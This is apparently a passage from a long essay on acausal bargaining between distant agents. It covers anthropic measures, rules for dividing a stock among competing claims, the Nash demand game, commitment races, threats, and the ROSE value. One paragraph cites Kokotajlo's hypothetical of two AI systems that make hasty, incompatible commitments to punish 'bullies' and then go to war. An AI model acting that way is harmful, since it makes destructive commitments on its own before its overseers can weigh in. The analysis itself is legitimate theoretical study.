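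UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies the same idea to individual observers. An observer's description has to specify a world and then pick out the observer within it. Suppose two counterparties live in the same world, and the shortest programs that locate them are 200 and 210 bits long. The first then counts about 1,024 times as much as the second, even though both exist if that world does. A compromise weighted by this measure therefore favours agents that are easy to locate as well as agents in simple worlds.

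It is disputed whether such a measure describes anything beyond the agent's own priorities. According to Dai, updateless decision theory treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence) as different preferences. He asks whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences come from. If a measure is a preference, two agents can weight the same world differently without either making a mistake.

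### Infinitely many claimants

A finite total solves part of the resource problem. Suppose that there are infinitely many possible agents and that an agent with 100 units gives each one a share in proportion to its weight. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, and the shares are 50 units, 25, 12.5 and so on. However long the list, the shares never total more than 100. More generally, if claimant i has weight wᵢ and all the weights add up to a finite number W, its share is

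100 × wᵢ/W.

Equal weights can't do this, because infinitely many equal shares above zero would add up to more than the budget, and shares of zero would distribute none of it. The weights must also shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. The sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, grows without limit.

Weights based on description length have a finite total as long as no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program then takes up its own part of the space of possible bit strings. The single-bit program 0 takes up half of that space, because no other program can start with 0, and a ten-bit program takes up 1/1,024. The weights therefore can't add up to more than 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

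However, proportional shares can be too small to secure anyone's cooperation. In the example where the weights halve each time, only the first nine claimants get at least 0.1 units, and all the others together get less than 0.2. An agent also needs a reason to divide its budget in proportion to the weights. A weighted compromise provides that reason when utilities are logarithmic, but not when they are linear.

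### Whose language, and whose prior?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a programming language with a one-word command for building spirals, a civilisation devoted to spirals has a short description and therefore a high weight. In other languages, it may take many more bits to describe. A translator from one general-purpose language to another has a fixed length, so switching languages can add at most that length to the shortest description of anything. But if the translator takes 100 bits, the switch could change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

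When people use Solomonoff's prior to predict a long series of observations, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. For an updateless agent, the choice matters just as much however much evidence it sees, because the agent uses observations to tell which part of its policy to carry out, not to change the weights by which it chose the policy. If the initial language favoured spirals, evidence about the actual world won't reduce their claim.

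Armstrong asks how agents that have never met could share a prior. Disagreement about the prior can remove most of the gains even if everyone follows the same weighting scheme. Suppose two agents use prior weights and agree that each has a 0.5 probability of existing. Each gives 1, and before knowing whether it will exist, each expects a net gain of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If instead each assigns itself a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, each gives only 0.25 and, by its own estimates, expects to gain 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.03125 = 0.025, a tenth as much.

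The weight of a civilisation with common goals in a simple world is more likely to be roughly similar across all reasonable languages than the weight of a rare one, whose description is long in one language and may be much shorter in another. A pre-existence deal includes every possible agent, so it can't leave out the rare civilisations, for which the choice of language matters most.

### Trading small worlds for large ones

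Uncertainty about the size of the world creates another opportunity for trade. Physicists estimate that the accessible universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations, but earlier thinkers took seriously the possibility that there was no limit. Someone who values total wellbeing would have cared far more about influence in a vast universe than in a small one, while someone with modest personal aims might have cared about both equally. They could have agreed that the first would pay the second $1 million if the universe proved small, and the second would pay the first $100,000 if it proved vast.

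A single person unsure which moral theory is correct could face the same choice. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which delegates represent each theory in proportion to its probability. Delegates who care about total wellbeing would trade their votes in small worlds for votes in large ones. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai recalls suggesting that a person in this universe might therefore have reason to act as if those delegates had already traded away their influence here.

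Suppose a small world with 100 units of resources and a large world with 10,000 are equally likely, and two groups of delegates each control half the resources in both. One group values resources in proportion to their quantity, and the other values their logarithm. If the first group gives the second its 50 units in the small world in return for 100 units in the large one, its expected total rises from 2,525 units to 2,550. The second group doubles its resources in the small world and gives up only 2% of them in the large one, so it also gains, and both groups would agree to the trade.

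If the world turns out to be small, the goals of the first group get nothing. Dai still cared about unused potential in this universe even when he imagined being certain that it was small, which suggested to him that no such deal had been made in his case. He also grants that someone who values total wellbeing might reject the whole argument. Armstrong's complaint about late insurance applies less strongly here, because a person who can't bargain before existing can still make a deal about the size of the universe while unsure of it.

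Delegates can make the same exchange across people with different amounts of influence. Suppose influence is skewed, so that the least influential 75% of people account for only 38% of the total impact. Delegates who care about each person's conduct might take control of that 75%, and delegates who care about total impact might take the other 25%, who account for 62% of the impact. Both would do better than if each controlled half of every group. Ordinary people would then mostly follow moral rules, and leaders would try to maximise total welfare.

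How much a trade favours large worlds depends on the measure used to weight them. If every unit of resources counts equally, a party that cares about the total should give up all its influence in finite worlds for any chance of influence in an infinite one. UDASSA can remove this incentive because it halves a place's weight for each extra bit needed to locate it. If one world has 1,024 times as many places as another, locating each place takes about ten more bits, so each counts about 1/1,024 as much and the two worlds' places have about the same total weight. An agent using that measure has no reason to trade away its influence in a small world merely because another world is larger.

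## Rules for dividing a stock that is smaller than the sum of the claims

Weighting possible counterparties by a measure keeps their shares within the budget but ignores how much each one wants. A counterparty with half the total weight gets 50 of the agent's 100 units even if 30 would satisfy it. Economists have developed rules that start from the amounts people claim and reduce them so that the total fits what is available.

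### The claims problem

A claims problem, or bankruptcy problem, arises when several people have claims on a stock that is too small to meet them all, such as the assets of a failed firm that owes more than it owns. Barry O'Neill formalized it mathematically in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (circulated in 1980, published in a journal in 1982). *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the large literature that followed.

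Let E be the stock, cᵢ the claim of party i and xᵢ its award. The claims add up to at least E. Each award is between zero and the party's claim, and the awards add up to E. A division rule picks one set of awards for each such combination of stock and claims.

These economists had creditors, heirs and taxpayers in mind, so applying their rules to acausal demands is an imperfect extrapolation. A bankrupt estate is divided entirely among its claimants, but the agent with 100 units may want some for itself. It could set those aside and divide the rest, or enter its own claim. A creditor who receives half of what she is owed can also still use that money, whereas a counterparty that receives half of its demand may refuse to cooperate. The rules therefore suit counterparties that would accept less than they demand.

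### Four rules and a priority order

Suppose the agent divides all 100 units among A, B and C, who claim 30, 60 and 90. The claims total 180.

- The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim, which is 100/180, or about 56%.
- Constrained equal awards, or "equal awards" for short, pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. An equal split would be 33.3 units each. A wants only 30, so B and C share the other 70.
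- Constrained equal losses, or "equal losses", leaves everyone short by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than nothing. The total shortfall is 80, so each party gets 26.7 units less than it claims.
- The Talmud rule changes its method at the point where everyone has half of their claim. Below that point it applies equal awards to the half-claims, and above it everyone keeps their half and the rest goes out by equal losses. The half-claims of 15, 30 and 45 use 90 units. The last 10 go to C, which is still the furthest from its full claim.

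| Rule | A | B | C | C if it splits into three | C if it claims 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Equal awards | 30 | 35 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Equal losses | 3.3 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 42 | 100 |
| Talmud | 15 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 55 |

The Talmud rule comes from a passage in the Babylonian Talmud about a man who left too little to pay what he had promised his three wives. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, explain the passage by a principle found elsewhere in the Talmud, equal division of the contested amount. Under the rule, every two parties divide their combined share by this principle. For example, A and B receive 45 units between them. A claims only 30 of these, so it concedes 15 to B, while B claims all 45 and concedes nothing. They split the contested 30 equally, which gives A 15 and B 30,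 as in the table. The same calculation works for A and C and for B and C. No other rule divides every pair's combined share this way in every problem.

A strict priority order meets one party's claim in full before the next party gets anything. The order A, B, C gives them 30, 60 and 10 units, while the reverse order gives A nothing, B 10 and C 90. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel 2026) describes priority classes, in which several parties share a rank and divide whatever reaches it by another rule. The reciprocal view in effect ranks counterparties by expected return, but an agent could instead rank them by existence probability. C gets at least 10 units in any order, because A and B together claim only 90. A or B could get nothing, and a party that can expect nothing from the agent has no reason to cooperate with it.

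### One claimant or three

The agent can't inspect a distant civilisation to check who it is and what it is owed, as a court can with a creditor. If C poses as three claimants with claims of 30 each, then under equal awards each of the five apparent claimants gets 20 units, so C collects 60 instead of 35. If C poses as thirty claimants with claims of 3 each, it gets its full 90 units, and A and B get 5 each.

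Acausal bargaining can produce the same result without any deceit. If C is a civilisation with three factions, the agent might reasonably count it as one party or as three, and under equal awards that choice changes C's award by 25 units. Agents that count differently will expect different awards, even if they all follow the same rule.

Under equal losses, claimants gain by merging instead. A and B get a total of 36.7 units if they claim separately, but 50 if they merge into one claimant with a claim of 90. Under the Talmud rule, either splitting or merging can help, depending on the size of the stock. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, report a theorem by Juan Moreno-Ternero which implies that under this rule, splitting never benefits claimants when the stock is more than half the total claims, and merging never benefits them when it is less.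 Splitting reduces C's share from 55 units to 45 when the stock is 100, but raises it from 22.5 to 36 when the stock is 60.

Under the proportional rule, C gets 50 units whether it claims as one agent or several, because every unit claimed receives the same 0.56 units. O'Neill proved that among rules that pay out the whole stock, treat claimants symmetrically, respond smoothly to small changes and ignore claimants who claim nothing, only the proportional rule prevents claimants from gaining by merging or splitting.

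The running example shows why. If merging never changes what a group receives, B and C can merge into a single claimant with a claim of 150 without changing A's share. Either of the two remaining parties can then split without changing its own total or the other's. So A can split into 30 claims of one unit each, and the merged party into 150. Symmetry gives each of these 180 identical claims 100/180 of a unit, so A gets 30 × 100/180 = 16.7 units, its proportional share.

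Later theorems have reached the same rule by other routes. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) cites characterisations by Youngsub Chun and by M. Angeles de Frutos in which resistance to manipulation plays the central part. Schlegel instead considers an agent that divides its stock and then finds that the stock is larger or smaller than it thought. If the stock is larger, the agent divides the extra among the unpaid parts of the claims. If it is smaller, the agent divides what there is, treating the first awards as the claims. In both cases, the parties must end up with what a single division of the true stock would have given them. Any two parties who redivided their joint award by the same rule must also get the same amounts again. If equal claims must also receive equal awards, what remains is a continuous family of rules that runs from equal awards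 through the proportional rule to equal losses. The rules on the equal-awards side are proof against merging, those on the other side are proof against splitting, and only the proportional rule is proof against both. (Schlegel states that AI models generated the ideas for the proofs and that the results then went through human verification.)

### Inflated claims

C might also exaggerate its claim. If it claims 270 units instead of 90, it gets 75 units under the proportional rule and all 100 under equal losses. It still gets 35 under equal awards and 55 under the Talmud rule.

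C can't send the agent a false claim, since the two never communicate. But if C expects agents to divide their resources in proportion to demands, it has a reason to become a party that holds out for 270, and the agent could then infer this about C. Whether C could benefit this way depends on what it can commit itself to.

A simple way to stop exaggeration is to cap each claim at the size of the whole stock. C's claim of 270 then counts as 100, and its proportional award falls from 75 units to 52.6. But the cap removes the protection against splitting, because C could divide into three claimants with claims of 90 each, all below the cap, and still collect 75.

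Equal awards and the Talmud rule resist exaggeration by C, but not by every claimant. If A claimed 90 units instead of 30, its award would rise from 30 to 33.3 under equal awards and from 15 to 35 under the Talmud rule.

If all the parties can exaggerate freely, the choice of rule may not affect the division. In *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) study a game in which claimants choose what to claim and a rule then divides the estate. They assume that the rule distributes the whole estate, treats equal claims equally and never gives a smaller claim a larger award. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, the estate is divided equally, which would give A, B and C 33.3 units each. An agent that expected such exaggeration could divide the stock equally without using claims, but C would then gain by posing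 as three parties.

O'Neill's theorem implies that, under his conditions, only the proportional rule prevents claimants from gaining by merging or splitting their claims. But that rule gives more to claimants who exaggerate, so no rule that meets his conditions solves all three problems. An agent has to decide whether it is more likely to misjudge how many parties there are or how much they want.

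Courts discourage exaggeration by making claims costly. In the model by Zumer and colleagues, claimants pay per unit to prove a true claim and at least as much per unit, including any penalties, for a false one. Claimants report truthfully if proving a true unit always costs no more than it earns and adding a false unit always costs at least as much as it earns. For the proportional rule, this requires that true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least their face value.

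A rule related to the Talmud rule keeps claimants truthful over the widest range of costs. With three claimants, it changes its method when everyone has a third of their claim, whereas the Talmud rule does so at half. Claimants are then truthful as long as true claims cost at most 1/3 per unit and false ones at least 2/3. A, B and C would get 10, 30 and 60 units. Distant agents have no court to impose these costs. The nearest substitute is the risk that the agent will give nothing to a party whose demand looks excessive, which works only if the party expects the agent to do so.

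### Shares too small to use

All of these rules assume that any share of the resource is better than none. If each party needs at least a fraction s of the budget to benefit, the agent can help at most 1/s parties. For example, if the budget is 100 units and each party needs at least 5, the agent can help at most 20. If a thousand counterparties have equal claims, all four rules give each of them 0.1 units, so the agent uses up its budget and helps nobody.

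A lottery avoids this waste. The agent can pick 20 of the thousand counterparties at random and give each of them 5 units. With a 2% chance of winning, each counterparty's expected share is still 0.1 units, but the winners now get enough to use.

Lotteries also help when parties insist on receiving their full claims. The agent can satisfy either A and B together or C alone. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between these options, each party has a 50% chance of receiving its full claim. The expected awards for A, B and C are 15, 30 and 45 units, which are proportional to their claims because every party has the same chance. The proportional rule would give each party 56% of its claim, but the lottery gives an expected 50% because either outcome leaves 10 units unused.

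If the parties can use shares of any size and gain less from each additional unit, they would prefer a certain share to a gamble that gives the same amount on average. But in a very large world the gamble may carry little risk. Suppose a million similar agents each toss a coin. About half of them satisfy C and the other half satisfy A and B, so each goal gets close to its expected total across all their regions. This requires the tosses to be independent. If all the agents take their "random" number from the same calculation, such as a particular digit of π, they all choose the same winner.

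A lottery still depends on how the agent counts parties. If every party gets one ticket, C can raise its chances by posing as three parties and getting three tickets. The agent could instead allocate tickets by weight, so that splitting a party into parts doesn't change its total number of tickets.

### Shares in proportion to credence

The agent could also ignore demands at first and divide the stock according to how probable it thinks each party is. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a similar model for a person who can't decide between moral theories. They treat each theory as a trader that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the probability she gives to its being true. The traders can make deals with one another on terms set by the Nash bargaining solution. If they don't, each spends its own share as it likes.

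In their first example, Jane is giving away her fortune and takes two moral theories seriously. One recommends deworming pills for children abroad, and the other recommends local soup kitchens. There are no gains from trade between the theories, so she splits the money in proportion to her credences. Maximising expected moral value can instead give everything to one cause. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and by each theory's measure a dollar for its own cause is worth five times a dollar for the other. If d% of the money goes to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when all of it goes there. The linear weighted compromise likewise gave everything to the goal with the highest weight.

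In other cases the traders do better together. Suppose Jane is evenly torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating people at all. If each spends its half on its own cause, one funds fertility treatment and the other contraception, and they cancel out. Both theories also see some value in bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the two theories the values

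10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Both values are zero if the theories split the money and spend separately. The product of their gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is greatest when all the money goes to bed nets.

If the model were applied to acausal bargaining, each counterparty's starting share would be proportional to the probability that it exists and reciprocates. In the earlier example of expected returns, the agent gave A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%. These add up to 220%, so the starting shares of the 100 units are 40.9, 22.7 and 36.4. A wants only 30 units. If the agent divides the excess 10.9 units between B and C in proportion to their probabilities, B ends up with 26.9 and C with 43.1.

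This avoids the incentive to inflate demands, except where a limit like A's applies, but the analogy with moral theories is weak in two ways. Jane's credences add up to 100% because at most one of the theories is true, whereas any number of counterparties can exist, and each new one reduces the others' starting shares. The model also assumes that each trader already owns its share, which is plausible for theories that Jane partly believes. But on the reciprocal view, the agent owns all 100 units until someone offers it something worth having.

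Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider choices that can't be split. Each theory then gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in it, and the theories can make deals before the draw. Suppose 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in separate shafts of a flooding mine, and she can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values every animal equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. If the two are equally credible, drawing lots between the giraffes and the canaries has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Saving some of each is worth 6 + 12 = 18 on the first theory and 6 + 3 = 9 on the second, so both theories agree to that whoever wins the draw. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give the values as 16 and 8, which would lead to the same deal.)

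Where no deal is possible, the result depends on the draw. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it very unattractive, so they offer an alternative in which the agent takes the option most likely to win the draw. For an acausal agent, this alternative would leave the other parties no reason to cooperate, because every agent with the same estimates would choose the same winner.

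### Agreeing on a rule without contact

An essay from the American Mathematical Society describes a judge who divides an estate among claimants who are isolated from one another and don't negotiate. The agent is in much the same position, except that it can't announce its rule as a judge can. Distant counterparties have to predict which rule the agent will use, and the agent has to predict which rule they expect. If the agent uses equal awards and C expects a proportional share, C gets 35 units instead of the 50 it expected, and may not cooperate.

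Of the four rules, A and B prefer equal awards, which gives them 30 and 35 units, and C prefers equal losses, which gives it 63.3. If each party holds out for the amount it gets under its preferred rule, their claims total 128.3 units, which is less than the original 180 but still more than the agent's 100. They then need a rule for dividing the 100 units among these new claims, and they can disagree about that rule too.

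The procedures economists have studied for settling such disagreements lead to different rules. Zumer and colleagues describe a game in which each claimant chooses a number, and the average determines which rule is used from a family between equal awards and equal losses. With two claimants, every equilibrium gives the Talmud division. They also cite work by Carmen Herrero in which one procedure supports equal awards and its mirror image equal losses.

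Thomson describes another procedure, which gives each claimant the least that any acceptable rule would award it, then repeats this step with what is left. If the acceptable rules are those that never give a larger claim a smaller award or a smaller loss, the procedure ends in equal losses, the outcome C likes best. The parties would have to agree on a procedure without contact, just as they had to agree on a rule.

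They might avoid the regress if one rule stood out as a Schelling point. The proportional rule is the obvious candidate. It is the most common rule in practice, according to *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023), and Thomson traces it back to Aristotle. It is also easy to state and gives the same answer whether people think about dividing gains or losses. Equality gives different answers, because equal gains would give C 35 units and equal losses would give it 63.3. The Talmud rule also treats gains and losses alike, but scholars who had its results took nearly two thousand years to work out the principle, so strangers are unlikely to arrive at it independently.

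The proportional rule, equal awards and equal losses also give the same totals whether a stock is divided at once or in stages, but the Talmud rule can give different ones. Suppose one agent divides 100 units at once, while another divides 90 and later finds 10 more. Under the Talmud rule, the first agent awards 15, 30 and 55 units. The second awards 15, 30 and 45, then divides the last 10 equally because each party's remaining claim is large compared with what is left. Its totals are 18.3, 33.3 and 48.3. The other three rules also pass Schlegel's test for a stock that turns out smaller than expected. Schlegel reports a theorem by Hervé Moulin that they are the only rules that pass both tests, treat equal claims equally, give any two parties the same awards if they redivide their joint award, and give the same fractions when the claims and the stock all double.

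But these points only help if distant agents start from claims. An agent that starts from bargaining theory might expect the Nash solution. If no party has anything to fall back on, each values every unit equally and none can use more than it claims, the Nash solution gives A, B and C 30, 35 and 35 units, the same as equal awards. C's share therefore differs by 15 units between two well-known human ideas about fair division. The textbook chapter *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* accepts that there is no clear-cut answer to which division is fair. Human bankruptcy practice is also weak evidence about what other civilisations find natural, since human legal systems have influenced one another.

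Agents that agree on proportionality must still agree on what the shares should be proportional to. A gets 16.7 units if shares are proportional to demands, but 40.9 if they are proportional to the probabilities in the earlier example. The agents' estimates of these quantities must also match. If the agent thinks that C wants 120 units when it really wants 90, the proportional rule gives C 57.1 units instead of 50, and A and B get less. Under equal awards, this mistake doesn't change the division, because any estimate of C's demand above 35 units gives the same result. Equal awards may therefore be easier to coordinate on when agents know roughly how many parties there are but not what those parties want.

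The parties can also reach a deal without agreeing on a rule if each would accept the smallest share it would get under any of the four rules. Those shares are 3.3 units for A, 30 for B and 35 for C. They total 68.3 units, so the agent can satisfy all three parties and have 31.7 units left.

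## Demands backed by commitments or threats

The division rules treat demands as fixed, but what a counterparty demands depends partly on what it expects the agent to give. If C expects the agent to meet any demand up to 90 units, it has no reason to ask for 50. If it expects the agent to refuse anything above 50, it may settle for 50. The agent's policy also affects who makes demands. An agent that predictably hands over resources to anyone who would otherwise harm it gives every civilisation able to harm it a reason to make demands. So the agent can't list the demands first and then decide how to respond, because the counterparties choose their demands by predicting its response.

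### The Nash demand game

John Nash studied a simple version of this problem in the 1950s. Two players have 100 units to divide, and each names an amount without knowing the other's amount. If the amounts add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, both get their disagreement point, which is zero here.

Any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. An even split is one equilibrium, and so is 90 and 10, because the best reply to a demand of 90 is to demand 10.

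With so many equilibria, sensible players can still fail to agree. Suppose each thinks the other will demand 40 with probability p and 60 otherwise. A player who demands 40 gets 40 for certain, while one who demands 60 gets 60p on average, which is more than 40 if p is above two thirds. If both players are that optimistic, they demand 120 in total and get nothing. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) analyse such failures as "subjective equilibria", in which each player does what is best given its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

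The game extends to one payer and n demanders. If the payer has a budget R and keeps k for itself, and demander i asks for dᵢ, everyone gets paid when

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ R − k,

and otherwise nobody does. Suppose the payer has 80 units to give away and ten demanders each intend to ask for 8. If each has an independent 5% chance of asking for more, the deal succeeds with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred demanders who each intend to ask for 0.8, the probability is below 1%.

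An agent can avoid this by refusing only the counterparties that ask for too much, but it has to know which ones they are. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly and must accept or contest it. They sometimes end up in conflict even though they know each other's preferences, and the risk grows as the claim gets harder to see accurately. An agent bargaining acausally can't see the claim at all and has to infer it.

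### Commitment races

A player can avoid guessing by committing to a demand before the other player chooses. If A commits to demanding 80 of the 100 units and B learns of this before choosing, B does best by asking for 20. B would rather have committed to 80 first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out their steering wheel wins.

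Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other party's commitment, regardless of clock time. Kokotajlo argues that agents learn about one another while making their own choices, and that an agent that cares only about consequences will adapt to any commitment it already knows about. In acausal bargaining, an agent learns of a distant party's commitment by working out what that party would do. Thinking carefully about a counterparty can therefore put the agent at a disadvantage, so it may prefer to commit before it thinks. All the parties would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

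Hasty commitments can be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they go to war when they learn about each other. In Treutlein's case, two players share a goal and a third has a different one. If the pair insist on their Nash share of two thirds and the third player insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of half, the demands exceed the surplus by a sixth.

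Updatelessness may not prevent the race. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents would have strong incentives to do so before they had finished thinking. He first made these claims tentatively, but by 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important to work on.

### Whether good reasoners can ignore commitments

Some people think agents who reason well will stay out of commitment races. An agent can decide how to respond to a demand for 80 units without considering whether or when the demander committed to it. If it would refuse a flexible player who asked for 80, it also refuses a committed one. The demander then gains nothing by committing, so sensible players don't commit.

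DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, doubts that even advanced AI systems would all agree on what is fair. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk.) Counterparties may follow a different decision theory, and a counterparty that expects others to give way has an incentive not to reason as they do. Refusing high demands is also a kind of commitment. A player who accepts nothing below 50 out of 100 hopes that others will notice and ask for no more than 50, just as a player who demands 80 hopes that others will notice and accept 20. Each can argue that the other should adapt.

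An agent could instead demand 60 but promise to back down if the other side has made an incompatible commitment. As DiGiovanni points out, the agent may fear that others would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer to commit unconditionally.

Whether strict refusal is worthwhile depends on how many counterparties won't change their demands. Suppose an agent considers 50 out of 100 units fair, and a fraction h of counterparties will demand 60 whatever it does. If the agent gives in, the flexible counterparties demand 60 too, and it always gets 40. If it refuses anything unfair, the flexible ones ask for 50, and it gets 50 × (1 − h) on average. Refusing is therefore better only if h is below 20%.

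*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between commitments from ending in disaster.

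### Offers and threats

An agent that wants to refuse threats but accept offers has to tell them apart by comparing each with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the demand. Refusing an offer leaves the agent at its baseline and accepting one leaves it better off, whereas refusing a threat leaves it worse off than its baseline.

Suppose an agent values art, and a counterparty will make 10 units of it in exchange for some of the agent's resources, and none otherwise. If the counterparty would have made no art if it weren't bargaining, this is an offer. If it would have made all 10 units for its own enjoyment, this is a threat to withhold them. If it would have made 4, the proposal is partly a threat and partly an offer, because refusing leaves the agent 4 units worse off and accepting leaves it 6 units better off, before subtracting the resources it gives up.

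The agent faces the same choice in all three cases, so an agent that considers only the consequences of this one choice treats them alike. But the effects of its policy differ between the cases. Paying for art that the counterparty would have made anyway encourages others to charge for what they already do.

People who meet can often find the baseline by looking at what each was doing beforehand. Distant agents may have no such earlier period, because each may have taken the other's likely response into account from the start. They can also disagree about which baseline to use, such as what the counterparty would do if it had never thought about acausal bargaining, or what it would do if it were sure that the agent would never give in. Treutlein's doubts about the disagreement point in ECL apply here too.

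One way to test whether a counterparty is making a threat is to ask what it would do if it were facing a rock, which can't respond to incentives. A civilisation that destroys art only to influence others wouldn't do so in front of a rock, so the test counts the destruction as a threat. But the test also counts refusing an unfair split as a threat, since anyone would take 20 units from a rock rather than get nothing. In Chicken, each driver can regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, so if both refuse to give in to threats, they crash.

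### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

An agent can discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side does worse than it would have done under a fair one. For example, suppose two players play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first player insists on defecting once while the second cooperates throughout, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. The second player should refuse, because accepting would reward the demand. But it could accept a bargain that gave the first player 11 and itself 10. Both would do better than with no deal, and the first player would still get less than the 12 it would have received under the fair outcome.

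In a later version of his rule, the agent accepts an unfair demand with some probability. Suppose there are 10 units to divide and the agent considers 5 each to be fair. If a counterparty demands 6 and the agent accepts with probability p, the counterparty expects 6p units. The agent keeps this below 5 by accepting with a probability just under 5/6. In general, it accepts a demand d above the fair share f with a probability just under f/d.

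| Demand | Left for the agent | Upper limit on acceptance | Demander's expected share at the limit | Agent's expected share at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

The agent treats committed and flexible demanders alike, so nobody gains by committing to an unfair demand. The agent also does better against immovable counterparties than it would by refusing them outright. In the earlier example, giving way to everyone is now better only if more than 60% of counterparties are immovable, up from 20%.

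When conflict is very harmful, a small chance of it is enough to deter unfair demands. Suppose that in Chicken each driver gets −100 from a crash and 2 from a fair outcome, and a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves. The agent can then swerve 97% of the time against a driver who never swerves. That driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from a fair outcome.

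Honest disagreement about fairness still wastes resources. If a counterparty believes that 6 of the 10 units is its fair share, rejections waste an average of about 1.7 units. A variant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal gives each player what the other considers fair for it. The counterparty then gets 5 units and the agent gets 4, so only 1 is wasted. But a player's own idea of fairness no longer affects its own share, so it can threaten to reduce the other's share without reducing its own.

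The agent also has to consider what the counterparty can get elsewhere, as Yudkowsky notes. Suppose the counterparty needs only one agent to agree and can turn to a second if the first refuses. If each accepts a demand for 6 with probability 5/6, at least one accepts with probability 35/36, and the counterparty expects about 5.8 units. To keep the expected gain below 5, each agent has to accept less than about 59% of the time. Distant agents would have to allow for one another's policies without knowing how many such agents exist.

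### The ROSE value

Another defence is to choose a division that gives nobody a reason to acquire weapons. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed such a division, the ROSE value, for games in which players can pay one another.

Suppose a counterparty gets 40 by pursuing its own goals. If it helps the agent instead, it gets 30 and the agent gets 50. The agent can only make payments. Under the ROSE value, the agent pays the counterparty slightly more than the 10 the counterparty loses by helping, so both end up with about 40.

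Now suppose the counterparty acquires a weapon and can destroy 100 units of the agent's utility without losing any of its own. An older solution, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, starts from a fight in which each player tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, then divides the gains from avoiding the fight equally. Without the weapon, this gives the counterparty 60 and the agent 20. With it, the fight would leave them with 40 and −100, so the counterparty gets 110 and the agent −30. The ROSE value stays at about 40 each, because the weapon doesn't change how much the counterparty can get for itself or how much the two can produce together.

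When both players can act, the calculation gives one of them the initiative. That player picks an action and gives the other just enough to secure its help. The other then proposes the joint plan that produces the most in total, guarantees the first player what it would have gotten from its own plan, and keeps the rest. The ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value is the average of the results over both orders.

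This approach still rewards some threats. A counterparty can benefit from a weapon that it would use only if the agent didn't meet its demand. But the benefit depends on how much the counterparty gains from getting its way, so a more destructive weapon adds little. If a threat would make the counterparty 10 units better off and the agent 100 units worse off, the agent would give up about 10 units to avoid it.

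One objection is that sunk costs weaken a bargaining position. If a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away, the baker gets about a cent for it, whatever the ingredients cost. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, but that is harder for agents that can't contact each other.

### Safe Pareto improvements

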